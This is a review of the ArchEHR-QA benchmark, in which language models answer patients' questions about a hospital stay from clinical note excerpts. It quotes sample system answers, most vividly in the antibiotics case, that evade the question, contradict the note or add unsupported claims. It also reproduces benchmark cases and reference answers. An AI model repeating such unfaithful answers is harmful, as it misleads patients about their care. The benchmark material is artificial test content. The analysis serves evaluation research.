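# Safety and reliability of short AI answers to patients drawn only from their clinical notes

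## What the task is and how an answer can fail

Language models, the programs behind chatbots, can answer a patient's question about a hospital stay from clinical notes, the free text that clinicians wrote in the patient's record during the stay. The most useful note is usually the discharge summary, which records why the patient came in, what the hospital staff did and what should happen next. The main public test is ArchEHR-QA (pronounced "Archer"), a dataset from the US National Library of Medicine, which also ran competitions on it in 2025 and 2026. The model receives a patient's question and part of a note, must use only that material (the notes-only rule), and has 75 words for its answer. In an answer this short, a single false statement or missing detail can mislead the patient.

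### Why patients' questions reach a model

Patients are sending their clinicians more messages through portals, secure websites where they can also read their own records. Soni, Gayen and Demner-Fushman (2025), in *Overview of the ArchEHR-QA 2025 Shared Task on Grounded Question Answering*, count these messages among the main causes of clinicians' growing workload and suggest that software could help draft the replies. Reading the records probably raises further questions. Soni and Demner-Fushman (2026), in *A Dataset for Addressing Patient’s Information Needs*, point out that the people who write records often have different purposes from the patients who read them. For example, a discharge summary briefs the next clinician, but a family may read it to find out whether a treatment made sense.

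Soni and Demner-Fushman (2026), in *Automated evaluation can distinguish the good and bad AI responses*, observe that patients increasingly take medical questions straight to AI systems, although they are poorly placed to judge whether a reply is true or clinically sound. No clinician reads these replies first, so an error is less likely to be caught.

Unlike general health advice, these answers must come from the patient's own record. A textbook can answer whether doctors give antibiotics after a head injury, but why one patient received them depends on what happened during her care, which only her record holds. *Question Answering for Electronic Health Records* (Bardhan, Roberts and Wang, 2024) therefore treats answering from records as a different problem from answering from medical websites or scientific papers. The main consequence for safety is that medical plausibility offers little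 protection, because an answer can be medically sensible and still describe something that never happened to the patient.

Because the answer draws only on the notes, the reader can check it against them. Grounding means tying each statement in an answer to a passage of the notes that supports it. In *UIC-AIHealth4All at ArchEHR-QA 2026*, Arvan, Haeri and colleagues (2026) treat grounding as a condition of reliability, since nobody should base a medical decision on an answer they cannot verify. Before ArchEHR-QA, researchers had few ways to measure grounding in answers to patients' questions. Few systems for answering portal messages used the patient's record, and Soni and colleagues found no study that measured how well those systems' replies drew on it.

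### The ArchEHR-QA dataset

No public collection paired patients' questions with the same patients' records, so Soni and Demner-Fushman combined two collections. They took questions from HealthCareMagic, a public forum where people ask doctors medical questions, and notes from MIMIC-III and MIMIC-IV, two research databases of de-identified hospital records. They searched the forum for posts that mentioned an admission, an emergency room or intensive care. For each post, they ranked discharge summaries by shared vocabulary, after adding standard diagnosis terms to both texts because a patient may write "pelvic" where a clinician writes "inferior perineal". They then read the ten highest-ranked summaries and kept only those that could answer the question.

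The post and the note did not have to match exactly. Where details differed, the researchers edited the post and left the note unchanged. The annotation guidelines accompanying the preprint *A Dataset for Addressing Patient's Information Needs* (Soni and Demner-Fushman, 2025) give the example of changing an age from 56 to 58. Elsewhere, the researchers changed "mother" to "father".

The question and the note therefore come from different people. Both are real, but the pairing is artificial, and nobody can go back and ask what happened to the person in the post. The guidelines also required annotators to reject a note that contradicted the question. This was a reasonable way to get usable pairs, but it excludes patients who misremember their stay or dispute their record, and any working portal will have such patients.

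For each pair, the researchers and a licensed clinician wrote a short clinical version of the patient's question. They then labelled every sentence of the note as essential (an answer must use it), supplementary (it can support the answer) or not relevant. Reviewers changed nearly a quarter of the first labels. Most paragraphs with nothing relevant in them were removed, so the excerpt a model sees has much less irrelevant text than the original note. Finally, licensed clinicians wrote a reference answer of about 75 words for researchers to compare with a system's answer. The ArchEHR-QA rules for 2025 justify this length by citing earlier findings that users prefer a paragraph-long answer. Under the rules, answers should use a professional register, and translation into lay language is left for a later stage.

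The average excerpt has 381 words in about 26 sentences. Between six and seven of those sentences are essential, and about five are supplementary. The average reference answer has 73 words, about a fifth of the excerpt's length.

The dataset described in the 2026 paper has 134 cases, 104 from intensive care and 30 from emergency departments. The 2025 competition used 120 of them. The page that accompanies the data, *ArchEHR-QA* (Soni and Demner-Fushman, 2026), lists 167 cases in the current release: 20 for development, the 100 test cases from 2025, and 47 new test cases for 2026. These numbers are small for a benchmark, and one case is about 2% of the 2026 test set. All the notes come from one medical institution.

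### The antibiotics case

One case from the dataset shows most of what can go wrong. Someone wrote to the forum about their 88-year-old mother, who had hit her head and spent time in intensive care. They said that she had no heart problems, that her blood count and blood pressure were normal, and that she could eat and was breathing on her own. They asked whether the antibiotics she received in hospital were necessary. The details amount to an argument that she seemed too well to need them.

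The excerpt that the researchers matched to this post has eight sentences, addressed to the patient.

| Sentence | Content in brief | Label |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The heading "Discharge Instructions" | Not relevant |
| 2 | She began in intensive care and moved to the neurology ward when she improved | Not relevant |
| 3 | After a head injury, staff watch closely for swelling or bleeding in the brain | Not relevant |
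| 4 | Her scans stayed fairly stable, and her alertness, memory and activity recovered well | Not relevant |
| 5 | Her oxygen ran low, so staff took a chest x-ray, which pointed to a developing pneumonia | Essential |
| 6 | Staff started intravenous antibiotics for it at once, and she improved | Essential |
| 7 | Therapists recommended a short stay in rehabilitation before home | Not relevant |
| 8 | In rehabilitation she will work on strength and safety | Not relevant |

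The clinician's version of the question is why she received antibiotics during her stay. That can be answered with the reason on record, whereas the family wanted a judgement on whether the treatment was necessary. The same shift occurs elsewhere in the dataset. In a case that Soni and Demner-Fushman print on the data page, a 48-year-old asks whether an "invasive, risky procedure" on the heart was necessary, and the clinician asks why doctors recommended it. In an example from Soni and colleagues, a patient asks whether ERCP, a way of clearing the bile ducts through an endoscope, was the only cure, and the clinician asks why doctors chose it over continued medication. The rewording makes sense, because a note is far more likely to contain a reason than a defence of that reason, but it changes the patient's question before any model answers it.

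The clinician's reference answer clearly explains that the woman had a lung infection. Low oxygen led to an x-ray, which indicated pneumonia, and she improved after staff gave her intravenous antibiotics. It then answers the family's question by concluding that the antibiotics were necessary.

That conclusion is an inference, and the guidelines told clinicians not to infer anything that the discharge summary did not state, though most readers would accept it and a family would want it. The reference answer also makes a small error in saying that the patient improved right away. According to the note, staff started the antibiotics right away, but it doesn't indicate how fast she recovered. A second expert had reviewed the reference answers, including this one.

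### Three system answers and their faults

An answer is faithful if it agrees with the notes, even if the notes are wrong. It is unfaithful if it contradicts the notes or makes an unsupported addition, which is a statement that the notes neither support nor contradict. Omission is a separate fault, in which the answer leaves out information from the notes that it should have included. An omission is safety-relevant if it could lead the patient to act, or fail to act, in a harmful way.

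Soni and Demner-Fushman print three system answers to the antibiotics question, with raters' comments. The evasive one is that she received antibiotics "because there is no information available regarding the necessity of these medications", which is phrased as a reason but gives none. A second sentence adds that the discharge instructions point to some sort of treatment plan. The only support cited for either statement is sentence 1, the heading. The raters judged that the response does not answer the question, directly or indirectly.

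The answer's main failure is omission, since it leaves out the pneumonia, the x-ray and the recovery. It also comes close to contradicting the notes, because it claims they hold no information on a point that sentences 5 and 6 directly address. The word "necessity" offers only a weak defense, because the note contains no explicit judgment on whether she needed the drugs.

Other failures cannot be excused in this way. A woman asked whether her husband, who had tuberculous meningitis, was taking his tablets in the right order. The answer from Llama 4, an open-weight model that Meta released in 2025, was that the notes contained no specific order. But Soni and Demner-Fushman found that the note included a schedule for reducing his dose of dexamethasone, a steroid, in steps. The model had also copied the tablet routine from the wife's message. The rules permit the message as input, but it is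 not evidence of what the doctors prescribed.

The second printed answer to the antibiotics question contradicts the note. It describes the drugs as "a precautionary measure to prevent potential infections following the head injury", but according to sentences 5 and 6, staff were treating a pneumonia already found on an x-ray. The error is hard to spot without the note because much of the rest is correct. Staff acted promptly and watched her closely, and she improved and moved to the neurology ward. The answer also cites sentence 6, one of the two essential sentences. A possible "mild traumatic brain injury" is an unsupported addition, since no sentence in the excerpt contains that diagnosis. Of the three answers, this one seems the most dangerous to a family, who would not learn that she had had pneumonia and would have some reason to think the antibiotics were optional.

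The good answer attributes the antibiotics to pneumonia, cites the x-ray, and adds that treatment started immediately and that she improved. Raters ranked it best on all their criteria. But it too goes beyond the note, by saying that the pneumonia "could have potentially led to further complications if left untreated". This is true of pneumonia, and it helps answer the family's question by explaining why doctors would not simply wait. However, the answer cites sentence 5 for this claim, and sentence 5 doesn't say it. Under a strict reading of the notes-only rule, the claim is an unsupported addition, but the raters accepted it as appropriate general knowledge.

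Systems built on models available by spring 2025 failed to answer the question more often than they contradicted the patient's notes. Three medical students rated each of 2,800 answers from 28 such systems. In 23.1% of ratings, the answer did not address the question, and in another 31.4% it did so only partly. Raters found a statement that the notes contradicted in 7.3% of ratings, and added general knowledge that they considered acceptable in 27.3%, nearly four times as many. Current models may well fail in different proportions.

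Whether an answer counts as contradicting the note can depend on how much of the note the judge takes into account. The raters' guidelines in *Automated evaluation can distinguish the good and bad AI responses* (Soni and Demner-Fushman, 2025) include a model example in which the system's answer called a woman's meningitis viral. The guidelines mark this as refuted, on the ground that the note ruled out viral meningitis and gave the diagnosis as aseptic meningitis, which means that no ordinary bacterial infection was found. But the same note also says her meningitis was "likely caused by a virus", and the tests had excluded only bacterial infection, herpes simplex and Lyme disease. The verdict is hard to defend, and it was part of the material used to train the raters.

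### How the wording lets errors in

A system can quote, paraphrase or summarize sentences from the note. A quotation copies a sentence exactly, but sentence 6, "We started IV antibiotics for this right away, and you improved", is puzzling on its own because "this" refers to the pneumonia in sentence 5. A paraphrase restates the sentence in other words, such as "Doctors began antibiotics through a drip at once, and she got better." A summary merges several sentences into fewer words, such as "An x-ray pointed to pneumonia, and she improved on antibiotics." This summary leaves out the low oxygen, which was the reason for the x-ray.

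The reference answer's mistake with "right away" is an error of paraphrase. Every word has a source in the note, but that phrase is attached to the wrong verb. Llama 4 made a similar error on the same case when Soni and Demner-Fushman tested it. Its answer correctly stated that the patient received antibiotics for pneumonia and cited the right sentences, 5 and 6, but it described the pneumonia as shown by "a chest x-ray that indicated low oxygen levels". In the note, the low oxygen levels came before the x-ray, and an x-ray does not measure oxygen. This error would probably not harm anyone, but mixing up two drugs or two dates in the same way could.

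### Faithful, true and safe

An answer can be faithful to the notes and still be false. Suppose the shadow on the woman's x-ray was fluid and the doctor mistook it for pneumonia. An answer that gave pneumonia as the reason would agree with the notes but repeat the error. An answer can also be true without support in the notes, as the remark about complications is. ArchEHR-QA can measure only faithfulness, because the person in the post and the person in the note are different people, so there is no single patient whose actual condition could be used to check an answer.

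A faithful answer can still be unsafe. In another case from Soni and Demner-Fushman, someone asked about their mother, who had cirrhosis of the liver and fluid collecting in her chest. Llama 4 listed her two diuretics (drugs that make the body shed water) with the correct doses, and added that doctors would monitor her weight and urine output. The reviewers found that the note supported what the answer included. But the answer left out the procedure that had drained the fluid and her follow-up with the liver specialists. The drainage was already done, but the family still has to act on the follow-up and would not learn of it from this answer.

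The dataset's labels do not distinguish those two omissions by their consequences. "Essential" means needed to answer the question, and a sentence can be essential without having any bearing on safety. A sentence can also matter to the patient without being essential to the answer. The rehabilitation stay in sentence 7 matters a good deal to what the woman with pneumonia does next, but it has nothing to do with her antibiotics, so a 75-word answer about antibiotics can properly leave it out.

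The eight sentences also contain no information about whether she had finished the antibiotics or should keep taking them after discharge, so no system could have included it. Leaving it out is therefore not an omission by the definition above, though it may be what someone taking her home most needs to know.

### The steps an answer passes through

A system produces an answer in stages, and errors can occur at each one. First, a person or a model reduces the patient's message to a clinical question. The system then selects the note sentences to use as evidence, writes an answer within a word limit, and links each sentence of the answer to its source. The 2026 ArchEHR-QA announcement makes these four stages separate subtasks and limits the clinical question to 15 words and the answer to 75. The order varies between systems. In 2025, 20 of the 24 systems that teams described selected evidence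 before writing, and five assigned citations after writing. In a clinic, there may be two more stages, in which a clinician reviews the answer and the patient reads it.

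## Choosing which note sentences the answer will use

### From the message to a clinician's question

Some details of a patient's message are lost before a system reads the note. Messages in ArchEHR-QA average 91 words, while the clinician's version of the question averages ten or eleven, and the 2026 rules cap it at 15. Soni and Demner-Fushman explain in the paper that introduced the dataset that annotators marked the parts of each message they took to be its focus, then wrote the short question.

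A second concern in a message can be missed at this step. The woman who asked about the order of her husband's tuberculosis tablets ended her message with "Also he has a fever around 100-101 please advise". The clinician asked only whether there was a specified order for taking the medications, and the reference answer doesn't mention the fever. Her husband had spent five days in intensive care with tuberculous meningitis, so the fever may well matter more than the order of the tablets. A hospital note can't explain a fever that his wife reported afterwards, but a reply that omits it may leave her thinking it needs no attention.

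In two other printed cases, the clinician's version of the question also leaves out part of what was asked. The family of the woman with cirrhosis wrote that doctors had suggested a liver transplant, and asked for the best way to cure her. The clinician asked whether she was getting any treatment for the swelling. In the other case, someone asked about a patient's chances of survival after repeated bowel surgery and a blood infection. The clinician reworded this as a question about the expected course of recovery, and the reference answer covers antibiotics, wound healing and rehabilitation but not survival.

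In 2026, teams competed to automate this rewriting. Irankhah and Fodeh (2026) report in *Yale-DM-Lab at ArchEHR-QA 2026* that the organizers supplied no notes for the test, so a system had to shorten each message without knowing what the record could answer. The top-ranked system, described by Hosen, Hussein and colleagues (2026) in *HealthNLP_Retrievers at ArchEHR-QA 2026*, used Gemini 2.5 Pro, a Google model from 2025, and cut off anything past the fifteenth word. One patient with pain had listed two prescription drugs and cocaine. The clinician's question kept the drugs, but the system's was "What are the potential causes of the patient's persistent chest pain?" Cocaine can cause chest pain, so a search guided by that question could miss the most useful clue in the message.

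The system ranked first on the average of four measures of similarity to the clinician's wording, even though it scored 18.7 out of 100 on the measure that counts shared medical concepts and the runner-up scored 27.9.

### How selection works

The excerpt's sentences are numbered, and the selection step produces a list of those numbers. One method converts the question and each sentence into vectors, lists of numbers that represent meaning, and keeps the sentences whose vectors are closest to the question's. Another has a language model read the whole excerpt and choose the sentences.

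Hosen and colleagues' system grades every sentence from 1 to 5 and keeps those with a 4 or 5. If no sentence scores that high, it keeps those with a 3, and if the model returns nothing usable, it takes the first three sentences of the note. In the antibiotics case, these three are the heading, the move to the neurology ward and a general remark about head injuries, so this fallback would select nothing about the pneumonia.

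Researchers score the list against the experts' labels. Precision is the share of selected sentences that are essential, and recall is the share of essential sentences that the system selected. Strict citation F1 is the harmonic mean of the two:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

The competitions pool the sentences from all cases before calculating F1. In the antibiotics case, where sentences 5 and 6 are essential, a system that selects 5, 6 and 7 has a precision of 67%, a recall of 100% and an F1 of 80%. Sentence 7 would probably only add a stray remark about rehabilitation to the answer. A system that selects only sentence 6 has a precision of 100%, a recall of 50% and an F1 of 67%. An answer written from that sentence can mention the antibiotics but not the pneumonia that explains them.

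About a quarter of the sentences in the 2025 test excerpts are essential, so a system with no skill could select every sentence and get a recall of 100%, a precision of about 25% and an F1 of about 40%.

The wording of the question affects which note sentences a system finds. Hosen and colleagues compared the patient's full message with a short clinical question on the 20 development cases. The message gave 74.4% recall and 50.6% precision, while the short question gave 64.5% recall and 61.4% precision, for a slightly better F1 (62.9% against 60.2%). *LAILab at ArchEHR-QA 2025* (Le, Duong and colleagues, 2025) reports instead that the message alone worked best for their system.

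A system can also use both versions of the question, as the 2025 ArchEHR-QA rules allowed. But choosing sentences about a second worry would do little to raise its score. The annotators judged sentences by their importance to the question, and if that means the clinician's version, a sentence about the fever would probably count as a wrong choice.

### Three orders of work

Soni and Demner-Fushman tested three ways of combining selection with writing on the 100 test cases from 2025. They used three open-weight models, Meta's Llama 3.3 70B and Llama 4 and Mistral AI's Mixtral 8x22B. In the first arrangement, the model cites sentences as it writes. In the second, it writes the answer and then adds citations in response to a separate prompt. In the third, a program filters the note sentences by their similarity to the questions, and the model writes from the ones that pass. For comparison, they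 ran a method that copies the most similar sentences until it reaches the word limit.

| Order of work | Model | Precision | Recall | Strict F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cite while answering | Llama 3.3 | 65.3% | 32.8% | 43.7% |
| Cite while answering | Llama 4 | 62.4% | 41.8% | 50.0% |
| Cite while answering | Mixtral | 58.2% | 33.3% | 42.4% |
| Answer, then cite | Llama 3.3 | 59.5% | 39.8% | 47.7% |
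| Answer, then cite | Llama 4 | 56.9% | 47.6% | 51.8% |
| Answer, then cite | Mixtral | 49.7% | 45.9% | 47.7% |
| Select evidence first | Llama 3.3 | 67.3% | 29.0% | 40.6% |
| Select evidence first | Llama 4 | 59.2% | 32.8% | 42.2% |
| Select evidence first | Mixtral | 61.5% | 32.1% | 42.2% |
| Copy similar sentences | None | 59.0% | 38.0% | 46.2% |

Every model had its highest F1 when it answered before selecting sentences and its lowest when it selected first, though for Mixtral the difference between selecting first and citing while answering was tiny. The gain from answering first came entirely from recall, since precision was lower than in either of the other arrangements.

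Soni and Demner-Fushman attribute the poor result to the restriction on what the model could see, but the last row of the table suggests that this was only part of the problem. The copying method apparently used the same filter and reached a recall of 38.0%, so the filter must have kept at least that share of the essential sentences. The models that wrote from the filtered sentences cited only 29% to 33%, so they left out some essential sentences that the filter had kept, in addition to those it had removed.

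A similarity filter is also poorly suited to "why" questions, because the sentence that gives the reason may not resemble the question. In the antibiotics case, sentence 6 mentions antibiotics, but the reason is in sentence 5, which reports the low oxygen, the x-ray and the pneumonia without mentioning antibiotics. A good filter may still find sentence 5, because pneumonia and antibiotics often appear together, but less familiar connections will be harder to find.

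This explains how 20 of the 24 teams in 2025 could sensibly select evidence before writing. They could use something better than a similarity filter, and the strongest did. Le and colleagues first had a model answer and cite in one step, but the cited sentences changed from run to run. They then had Qwen2.5-32B, an open-weight model from 2024, select evidence 256 times per case, with enough randomness for the choices to vary. They kept any sentence picked in at least 14 or 16 runs, only about 6% of the total. In the version of their system with no length limit on the writing step, recall on the final labels was 77.8%, more than twice that of any select-first run in the table, but precision was only 40.6%.

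### Scores in 2025 and 2026

The official baseline for 2025, shown in the first row of the table, was Llama 3.3 citing note sentences as it answered. Nearly two-thirds of the sentences it cited were essential, but it cited less than a third of the essential sentences, and its F1 was only slightly higher than selecting every sentence would have given. Seven of the 24 teams that Soni and colleagues list had a lower F1 than the baseline.

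The team LAMAR had the best strict F1 on the final labels, 58.8%, with a precision of 49.6% and a recall of 72.0%. It used one language model to generate example cases and a second, with those examples in its prompt, to select evidence. The team Neural had the highest recall, 81.0%, with a precision of 42.8%.

Neural won the selection subtask in 2026 with a strict F1 of 63.7%. Majeedi, Gajjala and colleagues (2026), in *Neural at ArchEHR-QA 2026*, describe the system, which uses GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model from 2025, to give every sentence a relevance score and a reason. An automatic optimizer chose the prompt wording by testing variants on the 20 development cases. The model then classified each excerpt five times, and the system kept the sentences it picked in at least three runs. Precision was 60.2% and recall 67.6%. The next five teams all scored between 60.9% and 63.2%, and with only 47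 cases, their order is weak evidence of which system was better.

The rise from 58.8% in 2025 to 63.7% in 2026 may not come entirely from better systems, because the test cases and the scoring also changed. The 2025 score counted the sentences cited in the finished answer, so leaving out a relevant sentence while writing lowered it. In 2026, systems submitted their list of sentences directly. Stronger models have also been released since these systems were tested.

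### The UIC method: draft an answer, then select

Arvan and colleagues, the University of Illinois Chicago (UIC) team, start from the idea that it is easier to tell which sentences an existing answer depends on than to judge relevance in the abstract. Their system uses OpenAI's GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, both from 2025, and has three stages:

1. The model reads the excerpt and both versions of the question, and drafts one or more answers with citations.
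2. With the drafts in view, it classifies every note sentence as essential, supplementary or not relevant. A sentence is essential only if the drafts would lose their support without it.
3. It writes the final answer from the essential sentences and, optionally, the supplementary ones. A program checks the length and citations, and returns the answer for correction up to five times.

Suppose the draft answer in the antibiotics case is that an x-ray pointed to pneumonia and the patient improved on antibiotics. The system keeps sentences 5 and 6 because they are the only support for the pneumonia and the treatment, respectively. It drops sentence 7, which is about rehabilitation and supports nothing in the draft.

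This test is weak because it depends on the drafts. If the draft repeated the previous section's mistake and said the antibiotics were a precaution after the head injury, the system could keep the sentence about head injuries and discard the one about pneumonia. Using several independent drafts makes this less likely, but the system would probably still lose a fact that every draft misses.

The team's best entry combined seven configurations that differed in model version and number of drafts. It counted a sentence as essential if at least four of the seven did. This entry came third in 2026 with a strict F1 of 62.9%, while the team's best single run scored 59.7%. Arvan and colleagues attribute the gain of about three points mainly to the variety among the runs.

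There is less evidence that drafting first helps. The team's runs also differed in how much reasoning the model did, so the researchers could not isolate the effect of each choice. Majeedi and colleagues' winning system used an older model and classified sentences without drafting an answer. Soni and Demner-Fushman made a cleaner comparison by using the same models in each order, but when selection came first, they used a similarity filter. Neither result settles whether a draft helps a language model that can already read the whole excerpt.

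### Why a missed sentence costs more than an extra one

If a system writes only from selected sentences, its answer cannot use a sentence missed at this step, so recall limits how complete the answer can be. Majeedi and colleagues' system works this way. With a recall of 67.6%, it could draw on about two-thirds of the essential sentences, missing about two of the six or seven in the dataset's average case. The answer may still contain the missing information if another selected sentence repeats it.

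Some designs loosen the limit that selection places on the answer. Hosen and colleagues, like Irankhah and Fodeh, give the writing model the full excerpt as well as the selected sentences. Hosen and colleagues instruct the model to put the selected sentences first and use the rest to resolve unclear references, such as the "this" in "We started IV antibiotics for this." Even then, an answer can include much less than the selection allows. Le and colleagues told their writing model to cite every selected sentence, but it often left some out.

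An extra sentence does less damage at this stage, because the model writing the answer can leave it out. Teams can adjust the balance between precision and recall by changing how many votes a sentence needs. Irankhah and Fodeh combined three OpenAI models from 2025 (o3, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2). On the development cases, requiring only one vote instead of a majority raised recall from 42.2% to 63.6% and F1 from 53.4% to 64.2%, but lowered precision from 72.9% to 64.7%.

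| System (2026 test cases) | Rule for keeping a sentence | Precision | Recall | Strict F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majeedi and colleagues | At least 3 of 5 runs | 60.2% | 67.6% | 63.7% |
| Arvan and colleagues | At least 4 of 7 runs | 59.3% | 67.0% | 62.9% |
| Irankhah and Fodeh | Any one vote | 52.3% | 75.7% | 61.9% |

The third system has the lowest F1 of these, but it might be the best starting point for a patient because it misses about a quarter of the essential sentences, while the others miss about a third. F1 weights precision and recall equally by convention, regardless of how much harm each kind of error could do.

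Human ratings of the 2025 systems somewhat support favouring recall. Soni and Demner-Fushman ranked 28 systems by how well raters thought the answers used the notes, and compared this ranking with rankings by citation recall and citation precision. Kendall's tau, which is 1 when two rankings are identical and about 0 when they are unrelated, was 0.32 to 0.39 for recall and 0.11 to 0.16 for precision. Neither correlation is high, and neither accounts for risk to the patient.

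### How far experts agree on what is essential

All these scores treat the labels as correct, but the experts who made them often disagreed. Soni and Demner-Fushman labelled the sentences first, and clinicians who reviewed the labels agreed with 77.1% of them. In a second round, Demner-Fushman agreed with 84.7% of the clinicians' revised labels. (The counts printed beside these percentages work out slightly lower, at 76.9% and 83.3%.)

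Most of the changes were downgrades. In the first round, the clinicians moved 318 sentences from essential to supplementary and 212 from essential to not relevant. Demner-Fushman then moved another 323 from essential to supplementary, for a total of 853 downgrades. The final version of the dataset has just under 900 essential sentences. Experts can evidently agree that a sentence is relevant to a question and still disagree about whether an answer must include it.

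The reviewers could also see the labels they were checking, which tends to increase agreement. Experts who worked independently might have agreed less.

The published counts give a rough estimate of how the clinicians would score if their labels were graded against the final labels, as a system's choices are. Their strict F1 would be between 69% and 85%, depending on the unreported changes. The best system in 2026 scored 63.7%, on mostly different cases. Systems therefore probably still trail experts, but by much less than the difference between 63.7% and 100%.

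Revising the labels also changed the 2025 rankings. The team ArgHiTZ had the best strict F1 on the preliminary labels, at 60.5%, but the same answers scored 50.1% on the final labels and fell to twelfth. LAMAR rose from sixth to first. The baseline's recall rose from 21.9% to 32.8% with the same answers, as expected when fewer sentences count as essential.

Individual labels can be hard to defend. For the patient who asked whether medication could have cleared the bile duct without ERCP, the annotators labelled sentence 3 of the note not relevant. That sentence records that pus was draining from the duct and that doctors recommended at least a week of an intravenous antibiotic. An infected, blocked duct is arguably a reason why medication alone was not enough, and the sample system answer that Soni and colleagues print cites the sentence on this point. That citation is an error under the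 scoring rules. In another case, a medical expert who helped Le and colleagues concluded that the excerpt had no evidence relevant to the patient's question.

### Excerpts and full records

The task is easier than it would be in a hospital, because the dataset's creators had cut most of the irrelevant paragraphs from the excerpts. If a full discharge summary had 130 sentences, five times as many as the average excerpt, but the same six or seven essential ones, selecting every sentence would give an F1 of about 10%, compared with about 40% on the excerpts. A selector in a hospital would have many more chances to pick something irrelevant, including old results and plans that the doctors later changed.

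The trimming can also make an earlier loss permanent. Suppose the summary for the man with meningitis had a paragraph on what to do about a fever. If nothing in it was relevant to the order of his tablets, the annotators could have removed it. A system that noticed the fever in his wife's full message would then be unable to find that advice.

Differences in excerpt length may give little indication of how systems cope with more text. Excerpts average 21 sentences in the development cases and 34 in the 2026 test cases (Yurt, Karl and colleagues, 2026, *sebis at ArchEHR-QA 2026*). The UIC team's recall was 81.8% on the development cases and 67.0% on the 2026 test, but length may have had little to do with the drop. The team had tuned its system on the development cases, the two figures come from different configurations, and Arvan and colleagues suspect that the test cases were different in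 kind.

ArchEHR-QA's organizers describe using excerpts as a step towards answering from the whole record. The Soni and Demner-Fushman data release includes identifiers for the original notes, so researchers with access to the hospital databases could repeat the tests on full discharge summaries.

Other research has used longer records. Yurt and colleagues describe a 2024 system by Lanz and Pecina that divides a long record into paragraphs, retrieves the most relevant one and extracts the answer from it. One paragraph would not be enough for a question whose answer is spread over several. They also describe EHRNoteQA, a 2024 benchmark by Kweon and colleagues on which 27 language models answered questions about particular patients. Some of its questions require information from more than one discharge summary, which is closer to what a patient portal would need. However, EHRNoteQA did not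 require models to cite a note sentence for each statement, a requirement that ArchEHR-QA introduced, so EHRNoteQA's scores cannot directly measure how often a model overlooks an essential sentence in a full record.

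## Answering only from the notes: what the rule prevents and what it costs

The notes-only rule limits what a system may write after it has selected its evidence. The rule is meant to keep out statements that are medically plausible but may not be true of the patient. It also keeps out explanations the patient may need, and it does not protect against errors in the notes.

### How teams put the rule to a model

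Teams usually put the rule in the prompt. Yurt and colleagues, who competed in 2026 as the team sebis, wrote their answers with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight OpenAI model from 2025. They told it to use only information explicitly stated in the excerpt, to add no outside medical knowledge, and not to "speculate or infer beyond what is documented". If the note did not fully answer the question, the model had to give "a faithful response limited to the documented information".

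That last instruction requires the model to stay within the note, but not to warn the patient that the question remains unanswered. The model can comply by listing related facts, and the patient may not notice that the reply answers something else.

Hosen and colleagues tried to keep outside knowledge out of the answers partly by having Gemini 2.5 Pro write as a clinical documentation specialist. As proof that this worked, they cite a score of 38.7 out of 100 on MEDCON, which measures how much an answer's medical concepts overlap with those in a reference text. But with a score that low, the answers could still contain many concepts that appear in neither the reference answer nor the note.

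The competition's rule has also changed. The 2025 guidelines barred external data and knowledge, but the organisers later relaxed this, according to a brief remark in *LIMICS at ArchEHR-QA 2025* (Remaki, Violle and colleagues, 2025). According to Majeedi and colleagues, the 2026 task description again calls for answers "using only information from the notes".

### Why the instruction is not enough

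Remaki and colleagues had their model rewrite its answer using only the sentences it had selected as essential. That keeps out the rest of the note, but the model still has the general medical knowledge it learned in training. Yurt and colleagues warn that the models they tested are prone to hallucinations and false conclusions.

Models do not reliably follow even simple instructions. Arvan and colleagues gave GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 the 75-word limit and rules on citations and format. On the test cases, only 64.3% of first attempts passed all the checks, and nearly all the failures were too long. A program returned each failed answer with the specific error, and every answer passed within five attempts. The program could easily count words, but it could not check in the same way whether a cited sentence supported the claim attached to it.

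In *MAM-AI*, Ren (2026) measured how often models go beyond their sources when they have the right material. Ren built a question-answering app for nurses and midwives in Zanzibar and tested three models on 2,989 questions about maternal and newborn care. Each model received up to three guideline passages graded as highly relevant, so a poor search could not explain an error. A language model trained to detect hallucinations flagged suspect answers, and GPT-5 then reread those and classified their faults. For the last column of the table, GPT-5 also read 50 unflagged answers per row, and Ren extrapolated the result to the remaining unflagged answers.

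| Model | Prompt | Contradictions | Unsupported additions | Answers with either | Projected estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 E4B | Plain | 51 | 28 | 2.6% | 19.1% |
| Gemma 4 E4B | Asks for more guidance | 48 | 58 | 3.6% | 53.9% |
| Gemma 3n E4B | Plain | 91 | 96 | 6.3% | 27.1% |
| Gemma 3n E4B | Asks for more guidance | 88 | 113 | 6.7% | 47.2% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | Plain | 16 | 59 | 2.5% | 48.2% |
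| Qwen3.5-397B | Asks for more guidance | 7 | 22 | 1.0% | 96.0% |

Ren relies on the rates in the fifth column, about 1% to 7%, and sets the projections aside because GPT-5 had marked sound medical detail as unsupported only because the passages did not contain it. Longer answers have more of that detail. Under the notes-only rule, however, such detail does count as unsupported. The projections rest on small samples of answers with no 75-word limit, so the exact percentages mean little. But they suggest that models often add material even when they have the right passages, and that the lower rates miss much of it.

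The test used guidelines rather than patients' notes. The prompt that asked for more guidance also let the model name standard drugs and doses, so it was looser than the ArchEHR-QA rule.

### When the notes do not contain the answer

Soni and colleagues describe a case in which the excerpt cannot answer the patient's question. The patient had spent 15 days in intensive care with severe abdominal pain, and doctors had found sludge (thickened bile) in the bile duct. The patient was taking Udiliv, a brand of ursodeoxycholic acid, which can dissolve some gallstones. The patient asked whether the medication would flush out the sludge and whether ERCP, an endoscopic procedure, was the only cure.

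| Sentence | Content in brief | Label |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | At the first ERCP, doctors placed a stent (a small tube) to drain a duct blocked by stones and sludge | Essential |
| 2 | They removed no stones, because the patient's blood was slow to clot | Supplementary |
| 3 | Pus was draining from the duct, and the advice was at least a week of Zosyn, an intravenous antibiotic | Not relevant |
| 4 | Staff stopped vancomycin, another antibiotic | Not relevant |
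| 5 | Liver tests kept getting worse, so the patient had a second ERCP | Essential |
| 6 | Stones and sludge had blocked the stent | Essential |
| 7 | With clotting nearly normal, doctors removed several stones and the stent | Essential |
| 8 | A final image of the ducts showed nothing left in them | Supplementary |

The excerpt does not mention Udiliv or any attempt to clear the blockage with drugs, and it does not explain why doctors preferred ERCP.

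The clinician's reference answer describes the procedures. Doctors recommended ERCP to place a stent, the stent drained a duct blocked by stones and sludge, and a second ERCP removed the stones and the stent. This is almost entirely faithful, and a patient could infer that a physical blockage needed draining. But the answer omits medication and the fact that the notes leave the question open. It would satisfy Yurt and colleagues' prompt.

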